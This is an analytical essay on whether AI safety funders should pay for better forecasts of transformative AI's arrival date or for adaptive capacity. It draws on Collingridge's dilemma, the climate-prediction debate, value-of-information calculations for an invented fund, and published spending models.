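# Adaptive capacity or better forecasts: how to allocate AI safety effort when AI's arrival date is uncertain

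## The choice between forecasting AI's arrival and preparing to respond

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Informed estimates of when it will arrive run from a year or two to many decades, but organisations that work on AI safety and policy have to plan anyway. They can put money and staff into forecasting the arrival date, or into preparing to respond well whenever it comes. Many do both, so they have to decide how to split their budget.

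A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. Dates forecast for different levels are not comparable. For example, one group of forecasters may ask when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and another when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the level by effect, as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. He chooses this level because most plans need to produce results before that point, as what follows would probably disrupt them.

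A forecast of AI's arrival is a probability distribution, and an organisation that plans only for a single year is unprepared for the others. Ord points out that when a forecaster says "four years", almost everyone hears "three to five", even if the forecaster gives real weight both to next year and to a date 25 years off.

Adaptive capacity is the staff, money, authority, information and prepared plans that let an organisation or society change course quickly and well. A regulator that already employs engineers, has the legal power to inspect an AI model and has drafted an emergency order could respond to a sudden advance within days, while one without these would first have to hire people and wait for a law.

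Dividing effort between forecasting and preparing is hard because AI's arrival is deeply uncertain, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities. The DMDU Society, which studies decisions under deep uncertainty, uses a similar definition, and RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also counts disagreement about how to value the outcomes. A roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply so, since every player accepts the same odds. With AI, people disagree even about which model of progress is right. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that the prospects for AI that improves itself depend largely on whether progress needs many small adjustments to present systems or rare creative ideas. People who answer that differently will produce different probability distributions from the same evidence, and neither side can oblige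 the other to plan by its forecast.

### Who faces the choice, and what the money buys

Philanthropic funders face this choice most openly because they publish their grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded both forecasting and preparing to respond. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of experts who forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a larger grant of $10,080,000 for the institute as a whole. Coefficient Giving also planned to spend about $8–10 million through a separate call for AI tools that help people forecast and reason. Its dedicated Forecasting Fund became inactive on March 30, 2026, but it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for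 work on transformative AI. At least some forecasting proposals therefore now draw on the same fund as other work on AI.

People disagree about what funders get for this money. A former top-ranked player on the prediction site Manifold, in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), put the effective altruism movement's spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and could find hardly any decisions that it had demonstrably improved. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who declared an interest, replied in *comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. According to that reply, the institute's work has informed AI companies' scaling policies (their rules for what safeguards a more capable model requires) and has reached senior US national security officials. Most of the details are confidential, but there is one modest public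 example of a forecast influencing a funder. Participants in a forecasting tournament expected AI systems to max out most existing tests within a few years, and that result helped prompt Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better tests.

Spending on preparation takes longer to produce results than spending on forecasting. Ord's examples are founding a research field or an organisation, training students, completing a doctorate, and rising through a large institution. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to start a field called "AI governance", and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. They add to adaptive capacity to the extent that they can work on whatever problem comes up. A specialist in one company's current product adds less.

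A research group choosing projects can study the pace of AI progress or train people who will be useful at any pace. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argued that governments should hedge against early arrival while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. An AI company has a narrower choice between funding a better estimate of when its models will become dangerous in some respect and finishing the safeguards early so that it depends less on the estimate.

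Ord thinks waiting until the date becomes clear would fail, because the uncertainty will probably last until the events are under way, when only crude responses remain. A wide range of credible dates also doesn't justify picking the convenient one. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not plan as though it will stay quiet, even though that is the more likely outcome.

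### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the general form of this difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know enough about the harm it will do to justify steering it. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

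The second half of the dilemma rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology as it spreads. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control just when people know enough to guide that control. Collingridge thought competition makes this worse, because rivals work on perfecting the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

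Forecasting aims to provide knowledge while AI is still easy to steer, whereas work on adaptive capacity aims to make steering easier later. Forecasting is an imperfect answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because early decision-makers lack knowledge of a technology's consequences and a timeline forecast mainly supplies a date. A government could know exactly which year transformative AI will arrive and still not know which law to pass.

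Most of the remedies in Collingridge's 1980 book concern the capacity to respond rather than forecasting. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), note that Collingridge criticised the dilemma and went on to propose ways of keeping a technology controllable. As Genus and Stirling describe these proposals, decision-makers should keep several technical options open. They should prefer choices whose errors can be found and corrected quickly, and choices with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the choice turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate the control cost, they should favour low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. These remedies have drawbacks; for example, many small power stations are easier to change than a few huge ones, but they give up economies of scale.

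On this account, inflexible technologies have long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these traits in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Developing the most capable AI systems seems to require at least heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, since it relies on expensive data centres full of specialised chips.

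Collingridge also warned that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built extra capacity as a precaution. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast looked correct. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. A widely believed forecast of early transformative AI could work the same way if it attracted investment that brought the date closer.

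Some critics object that Collingridge's work divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late, when technology and society shape each other throughout. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. The problem of influence matters for anyone funding adaptive capacity, because an institute with excellent staff and ready plans may be unable to carry them out if it has no authority over the companies that build AI.

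### The climate precedent

Climate scientists and planners argued over a very similar choice in the late 2000s. Many researchers wanted better predictions so that societies could adapt. In *A new dawn for climate prediction* (2007), Peter Cox of the University of Exeter called it "vital" to develop such prediction tools, and the article called for detailed decade-by-decade predictions instead of century-long simulations. The World Modelling Summit for Climate Prediction called for a thousandfold increase in computing power. When British prime minister Gordon Brown proposed a $100 billion fund to help vulnerable countries adapt, two UK researchers wrote that highly accurate local predictions from climate models would be the best guide to spending it. Pielke (2009), in *Climate Models are the Answer*, interpreted this as a plea to fund modellers in rich countries as a way of helping poor countries.

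These calls rested on a claim that few people had examined, that adaptation succeeds only if predictions are accurate and increasingly precise. Suraje Dessai, Mike Hulme, Robert Lempert and Roger Pielke Jr disputed it in 2009 in a book chapter, *Climate prediction*, and in a short article for the journal *Eos*, *Do we need better predictions to adapt to a changing climate?* In the article, they argued that society can and must make effective adaptation decisions without accurate and precise predictions.

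They gave several reasons for this. More research may not remove the limits on climate prediction. Decisions about reservoirs, for example, usually also depend on economic and political conditions, which nobody can predict well either. An over-precise prediction can do harm if a planner builds for it and it proves wrong. Research may even widen the range of predictions, a point made in Columbia University's *The Need for Climate Projections in Adaptation*, a seminar guide to the article. The four proposed that planners examine how each strategy performs over a wide range of plausible futures and choose one that does well enough across them. They concluded in the chapter that science funders would help society more by funding research on how vulnerable decisions are to uncertainty than by funding refinements to the next generation of climate models.

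The best case on the other side appeared in the same year. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, asked how much of the uncertainty science could hope to remove. They took temperature predictions from 15 global climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and split the spread into three parts:

- **Internal variability** is the natural fluctuation of the climate. Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each prediction and measured how far the prediction strayed from it.
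- **Model uncertainty** is the spread between different models under the same emissions.
- **Scenario uncertainty** is the spread that comes from not knowing future emissions, which depend on human choices.

They treated the three parts as independent, so the total variance is their sum. For the next decade, internal variability made up 40–60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominated almost everywhere. Emissions scenarios contributed very little for roughly the first 30 years and became the largest part over much of the globe only towards the end of the century.

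Better science can reduce model uncertainty at any forecast range and, for a decade or so ahead, some of the uncertainty from internal variability. In one earlier study, starting a model from the observed state of the climate halved the error variance of global temperature forecasts for the first decade. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that most of the uncertainty about the next few decades was potentially reducible. Reducing it would save money, because a planner who is unsure how high the sea will rise has to build a taller wall. Hawkins and Sutton called the potential economic value of doing so "enormous" and urged comparing the cost of adapting under present uncertainty with the cost of research to reduce it.

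They did not make that comparison, and "potentially reducible" is a weaker claim than it may sound. By their arithmetic, the near-term gains are modest. Cutting internal variability by 20%, when it makes up 40–60% of the total, reduces the total by only 8–12%. They conceded that chaos rules out any such cut at longer range, and that the estimated range for the climate's long-run sensitivity to carbon dioxide had narrowed little since 1990. They replied that limits may exist but that there was no evidence science had reached them. They also measured how far models disagree with one another, not how far the models are wrong.

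The two camps contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. A town can build a sensible sea wall without a precise forecast, as Dessai and colleagues held, though a better forecast might let it build a cheaper one. The camps disagree about whether the next pound of public money does more good spent on forecasting or on preparation. That depends on how far research can narrow the range of forecasts before the town must start building, and on whether a narrower range would change the design.

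There is little later evidence on which side practice has favoured, and it is mixed. *Challenges of Pro Active Adaptation without Prediction*, a 2014 conference paper, reported that planners still "almost invariably" drew on projections from the main international set of climate models, although the modellers had not designed those projections for adaptation planning. The planners also tended to pick particular scenarios rather than use the full range, which is close to the misuse that Dessai and colleagues had feared. But the predictions remained contentious. *Towards predictive understanding regional climate change* (2015), by Xie, Deser and colleagues including Hawkins, described regional climate information as urgently needed but "often deemed unreliable".

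Sceptics of forecasting were better received among researchers who design planning methods. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot, 2016), written for water planners, cited the 2009 article for the view that effective decisions must be made under unavoidable uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, still maintains that relying on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Others take a middle position. Richard Moss, a climate researcher quoted in Curry (2013), listed better forecasts as one of four needs, alongside understanding what information decisions require, finding where society is vulnerable, and supplying options for adapting. This seems the most sensible reading of the climate experience, though it doesn't settle how to divide effort among the four.

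The precedent applies only partly to AI. Hawkins and Sutton could divide up the uncertainty because they had 15 models based on shared physics and more than a century of temperature records. AI forecasters have no comparable set of agreed equations. Some of their uncertainty resembles that in the emissions scenarios, since the date of transformative AI depends on what governments and companies decide to permit and pay for, and better modelling will not settle that. Transformative AI might also leave little time between the first clear sign and the moment when a response has to work, whereas the sea rises over decades and a town can add to its wall as it does.

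### The sample fund

The sample fund is an invented foundation with one budget for AI safety. The fund estimates a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives early, a 40% chance that it arrives in the middle of the period the fund plans for, and a 30% chance that it arrives late. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and the scores measure how much good a plan does on an arbitrary scale.

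The fund has three plans. Sprint pays only for work that yields results within two years. Build pays for training and new institutes. Flexible spends half the money now and holds the other half, with staff ready to use it and agreed triggers for releasing it.

| Plan | Early arrival (30%) | Middle arrival (40%) | Late arrival (30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprint | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Build | 10 | 60 | 80 |
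| Flexible | 45 | 55 | 60 |

The scores reflect considerations that Forethought sets out. Sprint does worse the later AI arrives, because work suited to today's companies, technologies and politicians loses value as those change. Build does badly if AI arrives early, because the students will not have graduated and the institutes will have barely opened. Ord estimates that even a book takes about five years from first plan to real effect.

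Flexible comes second in every column. A fund that knew the date would choose Sprint for early arrival and Build for the other two cases, never Flexible. Flexible is attractive only because the fund doesn't know the date, which is also why learning the date would be worth paying for.

The fund's problem is easier than a real organisation's in one respect, because its board agrees on how likely early arrival is. If one board member put the chance at 80% and another at 10%, the first should vote for Sprint and the second for Build, even if both accepted every score in the table.

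## How to calculate what a better timeline forecast is worth

Decision theorists use "value of information" to mean how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker learns something before deciding. For the sample fund, the value of learning AI's arrival date before choosing a plan is the most it should pay to find out. To calculate it, the fund needs a set of plans, a set of possible futures with probabilities, and a score for each plan in each future, all of which it already has.

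### The formulas

Write p(s) for the probability of a future s, and U(a, s) for the score of plan a in that future. A fund that must choose now works out each plan's expected score (the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities) and takes the plan with the highest:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

A fund that will learn the true future before it chooses can pick the best plan for that future. It does not yet know which future it will learn of, so it averages over all of them:

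V(perfect) = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ U(a, s)

The expected value of perfect information is V(perfect) − V₀. The formulas for these two values differ only in whether the fund picks a plan before it learns the future (V₀) or after (V(perfect)).

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose a forecaster will deliver a report r, and the fund knows how often each report appears in each future. The fund can then revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule, P(s | r) = P(r | s) · p(s) / P(r), choose the best plan under the revised probabilities, and average over the reports it might receive:

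V(report) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | r) · U(a, s)

The expected value of imperfect information is V(report) − V₀, which can never exceed the value of perfect information.

The last formula implies that a forecast is worth nothing unless it can change the decision, however accurate or surprising it is. Suppose the same plan comes out best after every possible report. The revised probabilities, averaged over the reports, equal the original ones, because a fund that expected to revise its estimate upwards should have done so already. The plan therefore has the same expected score with or without the report, so the forecast's value is zero.

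The same formula never gives a forecast a negative value, because a fund can always ignore the report. That assumes people use forecasts properly, but *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who abandon promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster project that turns out worse. Their mistake is to treat the median date as a deadline. If there is a 50% chance that AI arrives before a slow project pays off, the project keeps half its expected value, so it is still better than a quick project that is less than half as good.

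### The sample fund's sums

With a 30% chance of early arrival, 40% of middle and 30% of late, the expected scores are:

- Sprint: 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 40
- Build: 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 51
- Flexible: 0.3 × 45 + 0.4 × 55 + 0.3 × 60 = 53.5

With perfect foresight, the fund would choose Sprint for early arrival and Build otherwise, and would expect 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 points. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 12.5 points. It would be worth more if the fund had no plan that copes with any arrival date. Without Flexible, the fund would fall back on Build, and foresight would be worth 15 points.

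Suppose the fund can buy a report that reads either "early" or "not early" and is right 90% of the time, whether or not AI arrives early. The fund will get an "early" report with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. In that case the chance of early arrival rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, and Sprint (54.1) beats Flexible (47.5). The other 66% of the time, the chance of early arrival falls to 5%, and Build (65.9) beats Flexible (56.6). The fund's expected score is 0.34 × 54.1 + 0.66 × 65.9 = 61.9, which is 8.4 more than without the report.

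| Accuracy of the report | Plan after "early" (chance of early arrival) | Plan after "not early" (chance of early arrival) | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Flexible (39%) | Build (22%) | 0.6 |
| 70% | Flexible (50%) | Build (16%) | 2.45 |
| 90% | Sprint (79%) | Build (5%) | 8.4 |
| 100% | Sprint (100%) | Build (0%) | 12.5 |

If the fund keeps the odds of middle to late arrival at 4:3, Flexible is best when the chance of early arrival is between about 25% and 63%. Build is best below that range, and Sprint is best above it. The fund starts at 30%, close to the lower edge. Even a report that is right 60% of the time therefore has some value, because a "not early" result lowers the estimate just enough to make Build the best choice.

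A report that is right less than about 57% of the time never moves the fund out of the range, so it is worth nothing. Between 57% and 80%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.19 to the value. Above 80%, each point adds about 0.41, because a report of "early" now changes the plan too. Improving a forecaster's accuracy from 60% to 70% therefore helps this fund much less than improving it from 80% to 90%.

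A perfect report on whether AI will arrive early is worth as much as perfect foresight, because Build is the best plan for both middle and late arrival. Once the fund knows that AI will not arrive early, research into how late it will arrive would not change the fund's plan.

A forecast's value also depends on the reader's own estimate, so under deep uncertainty people can disagree about that value as much as they disagree about the date. The previous section imagined two board members who put the chance of early arrival at 80% and 10%. The 70% report is worth nothing to either. If the first member reads "not early", the estimate drops from 80% to 63%, where Sprint and Flexible tie, so switching gains nothing. If the second reads "early", the estimate rises from 10% to 21%, and Build is still best. The same report is worth 2.45 to the fund, which puts the chance at 30%.

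Having a flexible option can make a forecast more or less valuable. Removing Flexible from the list would raise the value of the 90% report from 8.4 to 10.9 but lower the value of the 60% report from 0.6 to zero. The fund would then choose Build whatever the 60% report contained, because evidence that weak can justify the smaller change that Flexible allows but not a switch from Build to Sprint.

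### A model of when to spend

The sample fund chooses once among three plans, but a real funder decides every year how much to spend and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models that decision for a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has earmarked for AI risk, and who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

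The funder can buy research, which covers technical knowledge and skilled people, or influence over AI developers, through personal contacts or policy. Money it doesn't spend earns a return. Write M, R and I for the stocks of money, research and influence, and x and y for yearly spending on research and influence. With the model's default inputs, the stocks change as follows:

- dM/dt = r · M − x − y
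- dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03 · R
- dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25 · I

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget speeds up research by only 23%. Research slowly goes out of date. Influence fades much faster, halving in under three years. The factor c falls over time as more groups compete for developers' attention. The return r starts at 20% a year because the movement's money had been growing fast, then declines to 8.5%.

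Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. The chance of success if AGI arrives in year t, written Q(t), is an S-shaped function of preparedness: extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

Here p(t) is the timeline forecast, and the last factor discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly to allow for other catastrophes that might make the work useless. The forecast enters the model only through p(t), which makes it easy to swap one forecast for another and compare the best schedules. For the years 2022 to 2030, Cook and Corlouer found approximately these average spending rates, as a share of the funder's capital per year:

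| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The sooner AI arrives, the faster a funder does best to spend, however hard the problem is, but the date matters most when the problem is hard. A funder facing a hard problem and a distant date does best to save until it can afford enough preparation to reach the steep part of the curve, but it has no time to save if the date is near.

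The difficulty of the safety problem matters about as much as AI's arrival date. A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2050. A funder who could pay to learn only one of the two would have reason to compare what each is worth. For other decision-makers, other unknowns may matter more than the date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, models a regulator who decides how much computing power should go to safety. Learning about "capability spillovers", roughly the gains in AI capability that safety work brings as a side effect, changes which allocations are feasible for the regulator.

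Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, which is below every figure in the table. Funders could therefore have known to spend more without knowing when AI would arrive. A later addition to the paper supports this. Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random and found that the best fixed rate, on average, was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These percentages are rough because Cook used few random samples.

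The inputs are rough too. There are about 40, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The $32.3 billion estimate of the movement's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. Cook and Corlouer think the model's largest weakness is that it leaves out safety research funded by anyone else, an omission that matters most if AGI is far off. The model also assumes that the funder's spending cannot delay AGI. I therefore wouldn't treat the table as a budget, but the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

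### What correcting a forecast gains

Two months later, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate the value of timeline forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* compares two probability distributions for AI's arrival date. The short one has a median of 2027 and quartiles of 2025 and 2030. The medium one, from the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of 2039 and quartiles of 2030 and 2060. A funder's forecast can be any mixture of the two, such as 70% short and 30% medium.

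Cook worked out the best schedule for each distribution and then scored each schedule under both distributions. He did this for the main model and for an alternative with a single stock of capacity (skills, people, trust) in place of money. In the alternative, a group either builds capacity or "crunches", using capacity up on work that helps immediately. The scores below are discounted chances of success for a problem of medium difficulty.

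| Model | True distribution | Score with the wrong schedule | Score with the right schedule | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

The post's summary instead reports the larger gain, 40%, for a funder who moves from medium to short timelines, and 20% for one who moves from short to medium. But the post's analysis agrees with the table. Cook writes there that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from being corrected. The scores printed with the example schedules support the analysis, so the summary appears to swap the two directions.

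The asymmetry arises because early spending gives up growth. A funder who wrongly expects AGI soon spends capital that would have grown, while one who wrongly expects it later still has money when they discover the mistake. The asymmetry doesn't always hold. In the sample fund, choosing Build loses 50 points if AI arrives early, while choosing Sprint loses 20 if it arrives in the middle and 60 if it arrives late.

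Cook and Corlouer found that halving the funder's starting money lowered its score by 31%. Following the wrong schedule lowered it by 16% to 32%, so a confident mistake about timelines can lower the score as much as losing half the money.

Few funders are certain and wrong, and a funder deciding whether to pay for research doesn't know what the research will find. In the money model, a funder evenly split between the two distributions would expect 0.175 if it followed the medium schedule, the average of 0.178 and 0.172. If it first learned which distribution was right, it would expect about 0.193, the average of 0.213 and 0.172. Learning the answer therefore improves its expected result by at most 10%, and by less if some compromise schedule beats 0.175. Across all starting mixtures, the same calculation gives a maximum gain of about 12% in both models. That would still be a large gain for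 a movement with billions of dollars, but it would require settling the question completely, which no forecaster can do.

A partial improvement in the forecast is worth far less. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in short timelines moved by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even for a move from 40% to 60%. Gains this small are expected near the top of a smooth curve, where the loss from a small error grows roughly with its square, so an error a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss. The money model is less smooth in places, and a small rise in confidence can sometimes shift the best schedule sharply towards early spending.

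Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a short period before AGI in which the funder knows exactly when it will arrive. The funder's score rose by 36% when it could spend 10% of its money during a six-month warning, and by 56% when it could spend 20% during a one-year warning. These gains are larger than most gains from correcting a long-range forecast. They depend on the alarm never being false and on the funder being able to spend well at short notice, so part of the gain comes from adaptive capacity.

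### Which decisions depend on the date

All of these calculations start from plans whose scores change with AGI's arrival date. *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022) argues that most real plans are not like that. Miles Brundage, who was then a policy researcher at OpenAI and had worked on timelines himself, accepted that people should act differently if AGI were one year away than if it were a hundred years away. But he thought the right actions are mostly the same within a more reasonable range: assess the risks of AI systems more rigorously, get AI companies to coordinate, bring competent people into government, start serious regulation and do basic safety research.

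Brundage also doubted that knowing a date helps much with preparation. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI's ability to produce language and images would improve greatly. It did, but the foresight "didn't help us prepare *that* much". People still had to examine each system as it appeared, find risks that nobody could have anticipated, and persuade others who had ignored the forecasts. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped, beyond conveying that AGI was worth taking seriously. He thought surveys and expert statements had already conveyed this, and that slightly better ones would not persuade people who remained unconvinced.

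Brundage acknowledged that this is one person's experience, and it comes from policy work. A commenter replied that some interventions would use up nearly all of the effective altruism movement's funds, and that the probability of AGI directly affects whether these are worth funding. If a project is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the project's expected value. Asked for examples, the commenter named funding a leading AI lab, AI chip production, US political spending, and expensive pandemic defences that compete with AI projects for funding. Brundage agreed that funding a lab could be more sensitive to timelines than policy work, and said he would add it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post. He still thought it was less sensitive than it seemed, because a favoured lab could shape norms and public attitudes even if AGI arrived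 late.

*Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* ends with a list of what would change Brundage's mind, including historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research. He did change his mind, but for a different reason. He left OpenAI in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he maintained that many policy actions depend little on the exact date, but he now thought that most policymakers will not act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to show credibly that it is urgent, if it is.

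This gives forecasts a value that the sample fund's calculations leave out. Even if a forecast is worthless to a funder whose plan is already settled, it can be valuable because it changes what a government does. The formulas can account for this if they treat the government as the decision-maker, but the funder then needs to know how likely officials are to believe the forecast and act on it. Brundage also cautioned that even very rigorous forecasting might be followed by slow policy action.

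In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) came close to Brundage's original position, calling the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 one "of limited operational consequence". They considered it more important to decision-makers that informed estimates have moved decisively closer over five years. They would keep investing in innovation whatever the timeline, and adjust workforce policy as effects appear in the labour market.

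That seems right for a government deciding whether to take AI seriously, but wrong for an organisation choosing between one-year and four-year projects. The same RAND report acknowledges that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the institutional preparation it describes would have to be done much faster, or might come too late.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest that decision-makers underuse forecasts because knowing that an event has a 20% chance gives an official little information about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the timeline would shift under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. In the notation above, p(s) becomes p(s | a), a separate probability for each plan. The sample fund doesn't need this because nothing it does can change the date, but a government that could slow AI development would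 need it.

### Plans for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, is the most detailed attempt to match plans to dates. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

Some plans clearly suit one date better than others. Investing in today's leading AI companies pays best if the date is 2027, because by 2035 they may have lost value in a slump or been overtaken by rivals. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques also suit 2027. Outreach to school and university students suits the later dates, as does supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who need time to rise to more influential posts. Building up AI safety work in China also suits the later dates, because it would be slow and matters more if China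 has caught up by then. These are mostly decisions about funding and careers, whereas Brundage's list was mostly about policy, which explains much of why these examples seem to disagree with his.

Forethought adds that many plans are useful for several possible arrival dates. People who start urgent work in case AI arrives in 2027 form a research community that can turn to other problems if it takes longer. But some of the work for a 2045 arrival also has to start now.

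Forethought then compares how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at different dates, and calls this leverage. For work to prevent AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Later dates give the field time to grow. At the 10–25% a year that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. This growth weighs against the view, which people often assume, that early dates offer the most leverage because few others are prepared and the risk is higher.

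Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the second factor, the value of a future without takeover. They treated it as the chance of clearing four hurdles in turn, each probability assuming success at the ones before:

| Hurdle (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
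| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects and bargains well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Forethought lists 0.14 for Mia's 2045 product and 0.043 for Will's, but multiplying the percentages gives the figures shown here. The correction narrows Mia's gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75% and doesn't change the ranking.

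Mia's and Will's estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ about fivefold, mostly because Will thinks good enough values are much rarer. They agree more closely on the comparison between dates. A future without takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 by Mia's numbers, and 54% more by Will's. Concentrating on 2027 is therefore justified only if people can reduce takeover risk by 29–54% more in 2027 than in 2035.

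Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition. It thinks funders probably don't, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two. Funders should therefore focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, in its view. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on dates ten or more years away, because the chance of having avoided takeover is higher in those cases.

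These estimates are fragile. Mia and Will describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and Forethought accepts that the same exercise on another day could have ranked 2027 first. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows how a timeline forecast affects the decision. Leverage is estimated for a given arrival date, so it has to be multiplied by the probability of that date.

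Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two percentage points if AI arrives in 2027 and by one point if it arrives in 2035. Multiplying by Mia's values gives 0.42 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, so the researcher should concentrate on 2027 unless 2035 is more than about 1.6 times as likely. With Will's values, the threshold is about 1.3. A researcher who thinks the two dates are equally likely, or that 2035 is five times as likely, can skip the next forecast unless it is strong enough to move their odds across the threshold.

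## How accurate AI timeline forecasts have been and whether anyone acts on them

The sample fund could put a value on its report only because it assumed the report would be right 60%, 70% or 90% of the time. Nobody knows how often forecasts of transformative AI are right, because it has not arrived yet. Some evidence comes from how much forecasters revise their dates and how well they predict nearer events, such as next year's test scores.

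### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters gave new estimates in November 2026. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the research group best known for the AI 2027 scenario, moved its dates earlier (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind. He then hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects later dates, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also gave Patel an estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The first two rows of the table below come from the distributions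 that Ord published through Forethought in the spring.

| Forecaster (2026) | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, spring | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, spring | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
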